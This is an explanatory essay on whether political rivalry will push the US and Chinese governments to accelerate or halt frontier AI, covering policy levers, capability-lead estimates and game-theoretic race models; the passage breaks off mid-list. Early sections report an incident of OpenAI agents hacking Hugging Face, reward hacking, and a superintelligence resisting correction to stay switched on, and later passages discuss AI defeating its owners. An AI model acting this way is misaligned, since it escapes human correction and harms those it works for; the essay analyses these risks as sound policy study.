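# Will political pressure drive the major powers to speed up or halt advanced AI?

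## What would it mean for a government to speed up or halt advanced AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. A small number of companies in the United States and China do most of that work. Fear of falling behind a rival state pushes both governments to help these companies go faster, while fear of accidents and of angry voters pushes them to make the companies slow down or stop. A slowdown is a deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier development, and a halt is a temporary or permanent stop to building AI above some level of capability.

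### What governments would be speeding up or stopping

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. Both terms are vague, which is one reason forecasts vary so much. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts who gave even odds of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. The paper also says that many people now expect AGI within ten years and a few think it has already arrived. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so an American official who uses the term may mean products already on sale.

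Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. It requires neither malice nor consciousness. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding results, and a system can learn to get the reward in ways nobody wanted. Rendall and colleagues see early evidence of this in the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They worry more that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals would tend to resist correction, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) also describes a slower route to loss of control, in which people hand over one economic or political function after another until they cannot take them back.

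By 2026 AI coding agents already did a crucial part of the engineering behind new AI systems. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is one good record of what leading models can do. In one test, models had to build working attacks on the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview earned 57 percent of the available marks. It also passed 80 percent of the hidden checks on an unpublished programming test, and all the leading models did very well on the advanced high-school mathematics problems. These figures date quickly. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with a gap of about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

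### Who decides

In the United States, private companies choose what to build and when. *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares roughly $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The companies also understand their systems better than regulators do. Whether the government or the companies have final authority is still unsettled. After a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, even as American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

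Chinese companies also build frontier AI, including giants such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). But the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private effort towards it. Segal grants that Chinese companies' interests do not always match the state's, but he has little doubt that the state is in charge.

Beijing has more authority over each AI company than Washington does, but it would not necessarily find a halt easier to enforce, since it has many more companies to watch. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier companies in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. Washington could cover most American frontier development by restricting a handful of companies. Most Chinese developers also publish their best models as open weights,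 which anyone can download and run, so no government can recall them after release.

### The levers

A government that wants faster progress can fund research or buy AI for its own agencies and armed forces. It can speed up permits for power stations and data centres, since frontier AI needs a lot of electricity, and it can scrap rules that developers find slow or costly. Given the size of private investment, energy and deregulation probably matter more in the United States than research grants. The most drastic option is a state-led project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first.

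A government can also deny chips to a rival. This restricts the rival's compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that companies use to train and run AI systems. It widens the government's lead by slowing the rival, but doesn't speed up AI development at home. The United States can do far more of this than China can, because Chinese developers still want American chips.

The mildest formal tool for slowing AI down is licensing, which requires a company to get a regulator's permission before it trains or releases a system above some threshold. A compute limit caps the chips that a company may use. Halving a company's chips reduces its progress by much less than half, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute of the last. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds limits on using AI to automate AI research, the part of the process most likely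 to accelerate out of control. A ban makes it illegal to build systems above a stated level. A treaty commits several states to the same limits and needs verification, which means ways for each party to check that the others are complying.

Delaying the release of finished models gives testers more time but does not slow the growth of AI capabilities, because companies keep building at full speed internally.

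### Four outcomes

In an open race, neither government holds its companies back. In one-sided restraint, one government slows or stops its companies while the other lets its own continue. In an agreed slowdown, both accept limits on the pace of frontier development but allow it to continue. In an agreed halt, both stop the building of AI above some level of capability.

The autumn of 2026 looked most like an open race, although, oddly, the companies were asking for more restraint than the governments were. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some form of slowdown after a series of disturbing incidents, and that neither the Trump administration nor Beijing seemed willing to follow.

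Political pressure on those governments comes from foreign rivals, their own security agencies and domestic opinion, which do not all push the same way. Rivalry mostly pushes governments to speed up. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts."

Security agencies can push governments to speed up or halt advanced AI, since they want powerful systems for themselves and want to keep them from everyone else. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) quotes an April warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which expected AI capable of crippling governments and businesses within months. That warning can be read as a reason to speed up or to tighten restrictions. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances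 collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the administration was still arguing over how to release two new Anthropic models safely, just as a strong Chinese model came out.

Domestic opinion includes voters who worry about jobs or accidents, and also businesses that want to keep costs down. El Financiero expected a ban on Chinese models to be unpopular with American companies that relied on them. One San Francisco startup had cut its AI spending from $1 million a month to $100,000 by switching to a model from Shanghai.

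### Three dilemmas

International relations theorists have standard ways of describing how two states can end up in a race that neither wanted. In each table below, the first number in a cell is for the United States and the second is for China. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. The numbers here are changes in each state's safety.

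| | China holds steady | China builds up |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds steady** | 0, 0 | −2, +1 |
| **US builds up** | +1, −2 | −1, −1 |

Suppose the United States builds up first, purely for protection. It gains one point of security and China loses two. China can recover one point by building up as well, but both countries then end up less safe than they began. Rendall and colleagues think AI makes this problem worse than missiles did, because nobody can count AI from a satellite and the two sides may judge the balance of power quite differently.

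In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Greed leads both sides to race even without fear. The numbers now rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Racing gives the United States a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if China restrains itself, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and both get 2.

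In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it fears the other will. Each ranks joint restraint first and racing alone second, the reverse of their order in a prisoner's dilemma.

| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

That swap changes what diplomacy can do. If the United States believes China will restrain itself with probability *p*, and the ranks are treated as points, restraint is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is better when *p* is above one half, so inspections or a hotline that raise American confidence past that point can end the race. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 1 + 2*p* and racing is worth 2 + 2*p*. Racing is better at every value of *p*, so only a change in the payoffs,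 such as a penalty for cheating, would help.

A security dilemma can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. The safety table above shows a prisoner's dilemma, because a country does one point better by building up alone than it does when neither country builds up. If each +1 were −0.5, for example because a hurried build-up is dangerous to the country doing it, the table would show a trust dilemma.

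Much therefore depends on what people think the winner would get. Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. Believers in dominance expect the first state with superintelligence to keep it under control and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on every rival. For them, the best outcome is to race while rivals hold back, and the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. Believers in extinction expect humanity to lose control whoever gets there first, so winning would gain a state nothing. Believers in replacement expect AI to take over much human work without overturning the balance of power, and they see the race as closer to ordinary economic competition. Formal models of racing represent these beliefs with numbers.

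### How far ahead is the United States?

The stakes of one-sided restraint also depend on the size of the American lead. Analysts usually measure it as the number of months since an American model first reached the level of today's best Chinese model. Epoch AI found that the lead averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14.

CAISI (2026) placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in the spring. Its method comes from school testing, with models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to thousands of results and then checks when American models first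 reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's θ.

DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The choice of tests explains most of the difference between that estimate and CAISI's. DeepSeek V4 tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96 percent on one set of competition mathematics problems, but on CAISI's unpublished programming test it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI's estimate is more believable because CAISI committed to its tests in advance. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* reports that many labs buy training data for the benchmarks where they trail, so public tests will tend to overstate the abilities of labs that are catching up.

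By July the gap looked smaller, though its size depended on the skill being measured. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 about level with a model OpenAI had released six months earlier, and about level at hacking with an Anthropic model only four months older. Then the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a website. Axios based the headline of *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) on that result. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the same model significantly below the newest frontier systems at hacking, the skill security agencies care about most.

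Some of the smallest estimates compare test scores rather than time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the best Chinese model trailed by 3 percent on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, with a score of 81.1 against 83.4. A gap of a few points can represent months of progress when the remaining questions are hard. Only three of the top 15 models on that list were Chinese.

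By late November the trend had reversed, and the gap between the leading American and Chinese models was widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gave scores of 65 for the top American model and 47 for the top Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis index, a composite of many benchmarks, and suggested China's lag could grow to nine months. It blamed tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and better defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The index's methodology had also changed in the preceding weeks, which may explain part of the widening.

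These dates all count from public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the lead. The best estimate for early December 2026 is therefore a gap of six or seven months between released models, and perhaps nine between the best models companies have, released or not.

China's dependence on American progress is harder to measure. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the top American labs have about 16 times the compute of their Chinese counterparts, which on past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. Distillation appears to eliminate half of that lead. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling adds about three months, and a rule that halved American compute would shorten the lead by about that much. The lead might shrink by less, because Chinese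 labs would also have fewer new American models to learn from. But the Institute for Progress had little evidence on distillation, so its estimate of the effect could be well off.

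## Why would rivalry push governments to speed up?

In an ordinary industry, a lead of six to nine months would hardly concern a head of government. People who want the United States to race think AI is different, because the first state to build superintelligence could use it to dominate everyone else. Their argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence may arrive within years.
2. The first state to have it will gain a decisive strategic advantage.
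3. A rival with that advantage would misuse it.
4. A state that holds back hands its rival the lead.

Anyone who accepts all four has a strong reason to want speed, even at some cost in safety.

### The argument for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. To show what a technological lead can do, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. If each calendar year brings ten years of ordinary progress, a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would also put one side's weapons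 20 to 30 years ahead.

Aschenbrenner expects this advantage to defeat even nuclear weapons. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He fears that China could use such power to keep a dictatorship in place indefinitely. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order, but a robot force would always obey, and AI could check every citizen for dissent.

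He doubts that a treaty would work. He thinks the arms control deals of the 1980s were stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building a few more would have gained it almost nothing. If a lead of a few months is decisive in AI, a government could gain everything by cheating with a secret crash programme.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The first was a "Manhattan Project-like program", named after the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. MeriTalk reported that the plan included multiyear contracts and a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill a project's orders first. Commissioner Michael Kuiken argued in an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the United States had to move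 first. The Commission's next annual report extended the argument to quantum computing. According to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the commissioners expected the leader in quantum and AI to control the encryption of the digital economy.

By 2026 President Donald Trump had turned the idea into a slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote it along with an August essay by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, which stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a contest that will shape the balance of power for decades, but it focuses on cheap open models spreading through Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots, so that Chinese manufacturing and Chinese AI strengthen each other. China could win that contest without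 being first to superintelligence, and an American crash programme to reach AGI would do little to prevent it.

### How soon, and how suddenly

Experts disagree by decades about when AGI will come. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation collection, former OpenAI policy research lead Miles Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, assumed in the same collection that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away.

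Experts disagree so much that no government can rule out advanced AI arriving early, which is all the first premise requires. But sprinting makes much less sense if Kreps's dates are right, because a lead of a few months in 2026 is of almost no use in predicting who will be ahead in 2045. Mateusz, who writes for the research group Convergence Analysis, adds that a longer project leaves more time for accidents and surprises to affect who wins.

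The second premise also depends on progress being sudden. Rendall and colleagues note that in the 2023 survey of AI experts, more than half of respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Aschenbrenner's argument requires progress to be roughly that fast.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford who also wrote for the RAND collection, doubts that new weapons would arrive as quickly as the ideas for them. Even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, factories have to build it, an army has to learn to use it, and thousands of people with conflicting interests have to settle the details. Aschenbrenner expects robots to do the building, but existing factories would have to build the first robots, and a lead of a few months could run out in the meantime.

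### Nuclear weapons and the size of the prize

Fearon thinks the second premise fails against any state with a well-protected nuclear force. Nuclear weapons allow a weak state to destroy a strong state's cities without first beating its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet nobody can safely invade it. A superintelligent America would face the same problem with China on a far larger scale. The winner of the race could escape this problem only with a first strike that destroys every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence.

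A first strike is so hard because small chances of failure add up across many launchers. Suppose the rival has 200 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent per launcher, it rises to 82 percent, which still leaves nearly one chance in five that at least one launcher survives and can be used against a city. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the operation, so it would never know its real odds.

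The defender can make the attacker's task harder by adding decoys, smuggling bombs into the attacker's country in advance, or keeping missile submarines in inland waters such as Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Most of these measures also work against a missile shield, and a smuggled bomb avoids the shield.

The calculation is less reassuring if the failures are linked. A superintelligence would presumably look for one weakness it could use to disable the whole arsenal, such as a flaw in the network that carries launch orders. Fearon would disconnect that network from the outside world and give commanders printed code tables. He admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the generals. But he thinks that if AI could do that, racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them.

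Rendall and colleagues think Fearon's conclusion is too confident. They suggest that people guessing how a superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power could be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. That's a fair warning, but it does little to support the case for racing, because a president who cannot tell whether a disarming strike would work has little reason to order one.

Under Fearon's argument, a lead in AI could still bring smaller gains. The first country to use much better targeting might win a war over territory that its opponent would not risk nuclear war to keep. A lead could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk, and the side that cares more can outbid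 the stronger one. Superintelligence would make a country much better at fighting, but would help it less in a nuclear crisis.

Mateusz makes a similar point using the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was much stronger than its opponents but still did not get the governments it wanted. These cases are weaker evidence than Fearon's argument because the United States never committed close to its full strength.

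### Growing leads and stolen ones

The main reply to the sceptics is that AI will improve AI. Amadori and colleagues explain that believers in the dominance doctrine expect any gap in capability to grow once AI systems do most AI research, because the leader's better systems will also do better research. On this view, even a small lead would become impossible to close.

But the gap in capability can grow while the lead in time stays constant. Suppose that a country's rate of AI progress depends only on how capable its AI already is, and rises with that capability. A follower that progresses at the same rate at each level, but starts nine months behind, will reach every level nine months after the leader. At any moment, the leader is ahead by whatever it gained in the previous nine months. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.7 times as capable as the follower's. If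 it doubles every three months, the factor is 8, and if it doubles every month, the factor is 512.

The leader therefore has nine months in which its advantage might be enormous. If progress later levels off because of limits on chips, energy or physics, the follower reaches the same level nine months after the leader. To keep its advantage for good, the leader would probably have to stop the rival's programme during those nine months, by threats or by force. Amadori and colleagues find that believers in dominance expect a winner to be able to do this. The second premise therefore depends on Fearon's question after all, since China could respond to such threats with nuclear threats of its own.

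The two countries will not really have the same *f*. America's larger supply of compute would lengthen the lead, while distillation and theft would shorten it. Aschenbrenner himself thinks China could easily infiltrate American labs, and that a thief could pass on the key algorithmic ideas in a one-hour call. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would help China even more, because it would get an automated researcher without having to train one. Brundage agrees that the companies are far from ready to stop state hackers, but points out that a thief still needs compute to adapt and run what it steals.

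So if the United States sped up AI development without much better security, both countries would advance faster and the American lead would grow only a little. A government that accepts Aschenbrenner's argument should secure the labs before pushing them to move faster, and he says much the same.

Existing AI has so far provided little evidence that a lead can become uncatchable. Amadori and colleagues cite a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. But at the end of 2026 the American lead was still close to its earlier average, even though AI agents were already doing a lot of the engineering. A lead of that length is roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which would not let any state disarm another. The stronger claim, that a lead could become uncatchable once AI directs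 the research, remains untested because people still direct it and progress on the index has been steady rather than explosive.

### Who could be trusted with it

Aschenbrenner supports the third premise with China's record, including its mass detention of Uyghurs, suppression of Hong Kong and censorship of private messages. He admits he doesn't know what the Communist Party intends. A government that already does these things would probably use better tools to do more of them at home, but it is harder to predict whether it would try to rule other countries.

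The mechanism Aschenbrenner fears could operate outside China too. A robot army that cannot mutiny would be just as useful to an American president who wanted to stay in office, and Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Aschenbrenner himself says that anyone would struggle to resist the temptation of such power. The third premise is a reason to prefer an American monopoly to a Chinese one, but also to prefer no monopoly at all if that is possible.

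### The price of holding back

The fourth premise is true of a long halt but much less true of a short slowdown, because China could pull ahead only if the halt lasted longer than the American lead. If the United States stopped for three months while China continued at full speed, it would lose at most three months of its lead, and probably less, since Chinese labs learn from American models.

Advocates of racing need a large enough lead to use part of it for safety. Aschenbrenner imagines the United States delaying for six months during an intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, to make sure the systems are under control. He hopes for a two-year lead, which would easily cover the delay. The same delay would reduce a nine-month lead to three months and use up a six-month lead entirely.

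He also expects the lead to produce an agreement, because once China sees that it will lose, the United States can offer to share the benefits and leave China's government alone in return for a safety regime. Rendall and colleagues reply that China might attack first, and that the current Trump administration has shown little interest in using a lead this way.

Some evidence suggests that competition already reduces the time companies spend on safety. Brundage notes that companies now give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier some labs held finished models back for many months. Better procedures explain part of the change, but he also wrote in 2025 that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed the company to relax its safeguards if competitors did. Companies that respond this way to rivals in the same city may be no more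 patient when the government tells them they are racing China.

### Speed as a cure for uncertainty

Kreps argues for faster development because it would shorten what she considers the most dangerous time, the long period before AGI when every government knows that something powerful is coming but none can tell how close its rivals are. Her argument does not depend on any country winning the race. States that cannot judge each other's capabilities assume the worst, and she compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

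AGI could then help keep the peace. Kreps imagines governments using it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would affect the rival's economy. If both sides had similar forecasts, they would be less likely to end up in a war that neither wanted.

She assumes that governments can see enough of each other's test results, computing power and model disclosures to follow progress, and she concedes that a country which opens up alone could be at a disadvantage. Racing makes this openness less likely, because a state that hopes to win has good reason to hide how close it is. Uncertainty about rivals' progress may also continue after AGI. If progress speeds up then, a rival's hidden lead of a month would matter more than before.

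The same disclosures would also reduce uncertainty during a slowdown, when there would be more time to understand them. Kreps's argument is therefore a better case for transparency than for speed, and it doesn't support a secret crash programme. She wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure, and she sees the idea of AGI as a secret weapon for whoever builds it first as part of the problem.

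### A real race or a believed one

The fourth premise also depends on the assumption that China will keep going whatever the United States does. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, concludes that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He developed the argument with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which examines technology companies as power brokers in the supposed race.

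Companies have an incentive to promote the story of a race, because a government that believes it is more likely to offer contracts, approve power stations and restrict foreign competitors, and less likely to regulate. Mateusz recounts that in 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned the Senate that regulation might slow American industry enough for China or someone else to move faster. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners behind the Manhattan Project recommendation, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir. Rendall and colleagues see a resemblance to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats.

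The companies can have a motive and still be right, and some of them probably believe what they say. The calls for a slowdown from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI also fit the theory poorly, since a company that wants lighter rules has little reason to ask for restraint. Ó hÉigeartaigh mainly objects to the claim about what China is doing, not to the whole case for racing. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point let a leader keep its advantage indefinitely.

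A false belief that a race is under way can start one. Mateusz reports criticism by the journalist Garrison Lovely that the Commission called for a race to AGI without citing evidence that China was seeking AGI for a decisive advantage. If Congress funded the programme, Beijing would see an American project intended to dominate it and might reasonably build its own. The Commission would then appear to have been right. In a trust dilemma, two governments can end up in this position without either wanting it, if each has enough doubt that the other will hold back.

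Sacrifices by governments would be better evidence of a race between states than large investments and hurried releases, which competition between companies also produces. A state racing for a decisive advantage would concentrate its chips in a few frontier projects, even if other industries had to go without them. It would keep its best models secret and refuse to sell useful equipment to its rival.

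In 2026, neither the Chinese nor the US government consistently acted as if it were in a race. Chinese developers were still giving away most of their best models, and Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington had repeatedly loosened its chip controls, even allowing Nvidia's powerful H200 chips into China under certain conditions. This is evidence against a race, but it doesn't rule one out, because China could have a secret programme alongside its open one.

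The order of events would help show who started the race. Mateusz dates the prominence of the American race argument to 2024. Chinese plans from before then for a state-led push to superintelligence would suggest that China was racing anyway, while later plans that cited American programmes would suggest that the belief in a race had created one. China's response to American restraint would be even more informative. If the United States announced a short slowdown that China could verify, and Chinese labs kept the same pace, advocates of racing would have much better evidence for their fourth premise than they have now.

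## When is it in a state's own interest to stop?

Some advocates of racing say that a government has no real choice but to race, whatever it thinks of the dangers. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an online forum post that disputes this view, quotes one advocate: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." If they are right, even a government that feared superintelligence would do better to build it, because its rival would build it anyway.

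Whether stopping is in a state's own interest depends on how bad each outcome would be for that state. In the earliest game-theoretic model of an AI race, the players neglect safety to the point of disaster. But that model assumes that a catastrophe is no worse for a player than a hated rival's victory. If a catastrophe can be worse, a selfish state sometimes does better by stopping.

### Why rivals cut corners

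*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

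A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *E* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *E* is the enmity between the teams. At *E* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, differences in skill matter more than what a team can gain by cutting corners on safety.

The next step is to find the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. The table gives the resulting probability of disaster, calculated from their formulas with *E* = 1 and μ = 2.

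| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More rivals usually raise the danger because a team's own recklessness harms it only if it wins. With five equal teams, each wins a fifth of the time, compared with half the time when there are two, so each expects less harm from cutting corners.

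Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because teams can then judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can see exactly how far behind the second team is, and in equilibrium the leader's safety level equals that gap divided by *E*, the level of enmity between teams. With a gap of 0.2 and maximum enmity (*E* = 1), the leader accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster.

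There are exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if everyone's capability is public than if each team knows only its own. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams makes the race safer because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. At μ = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five.

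In this model the state with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck. A state whose score is *k* points higher than its rival's wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where exp is the exponential function and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. If two states have equal scores and one gains 0.1 by cutting corners, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 percent when *m* is 2, but to 99 percent when *m* is 50. States therefore usually take more risks when the race is more decisive.

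Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long the work would take, and it spent heavily to finish first. The example fits the model only loosely, since the war would probably have ended open publication anyway.

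Luck also affects whether it is safer for states to know each other's capabilities. Two states that learn this may relax if they are far apart or sprint if they are close. Sprinting is the bigger effect only when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead usually wins it. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, is above 6, and safer when it is below. Kreps's proposal that governments should disclose their progress would therefore help if luck had a large part in who reached AGI first, but it could backfire if a small lead decided the race.

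They also consider a race in which the loser's AI can also cause a disaster. Each state then spends less on safety, because its precautions protect it only from its own mistakes.

### Turning the case for racing against itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. They argue that under these assumptions a race would be so dangerous that both governments should prefer mutual restraint.

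Suppose the United States starts a crash programme. China would see a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the Americans finished. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger only under one of three conditions:

- **China does not understand what superintelligence could do.** But then China is not racing, and the United States has no need to race against it.
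- **China is wrong about how far the Americans have got.** But a project of this size would be very hard to hide, because satellites can see data centres and analysts can track chips and electricity.
- **China thinks it has a good chance of winning.** But then the race is close, and the Americans have no spare time for safety.

China keeps pace if its spies can steal the research. Better security would not solve the problem, because keeping the spies out would give China more reason to attack.

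Winning would also be dangerous. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could defeat its owner's as well, if the owner lost control of it. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave very little time to work out how to control it. Even an AI under firm control could empower a dictator at home.

They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. They give each state 10 points for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the order clear.) If the rival holds back with probability *p*, the expected score is 10*p* for restraint and 1 + *p* for racing. Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one ninth, about 11 percent, which is far below the one half required in the earlier example of a trust dilemma. They therefore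 think an agreement could survive quite poor inspections, but they chose the 10 without deriving it from any estimate of the dangers.

One of their own examples shows how a government that understands the danger might still race. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China will build it, with results just as bad. A government that cares only about survival would build. It would change its mind if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to less than 10 percent.

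The argument is aimed at people who accept the premise of a decisive advantage. Fearon, who rejects that premise, would see less reason to race but also less reason for anyone to start a war over the race. A government that wanted dominance more than safety would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

RAND researchers developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s, as RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) notes, and RAND's newer work covers both kinds of game. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) compares strategies that, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), depend on a state's returns from AI before AGI arrives, its beliefs about the costs, and its beliefs about when AGI will come. The early returns matter because a country that stops gives up income now as well as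 a chance at a future prize. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

### A model in which stopping can pay

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad losing control would have to be before a selfish state preferred to pause. Two states, a leader and a follower, each choose whether to race or pause. The result depends on four quantities:

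- **The capability gap, Δ.** This is the leader's advantage in compute, research and wealth. It is 0 at parity.
- **The winner's advantage, *W*.** Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 the winner takes everything. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons is a reason to think *W* is smaller.
- **The cost of losing control, *C*.** A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states, whichever of them causes it.
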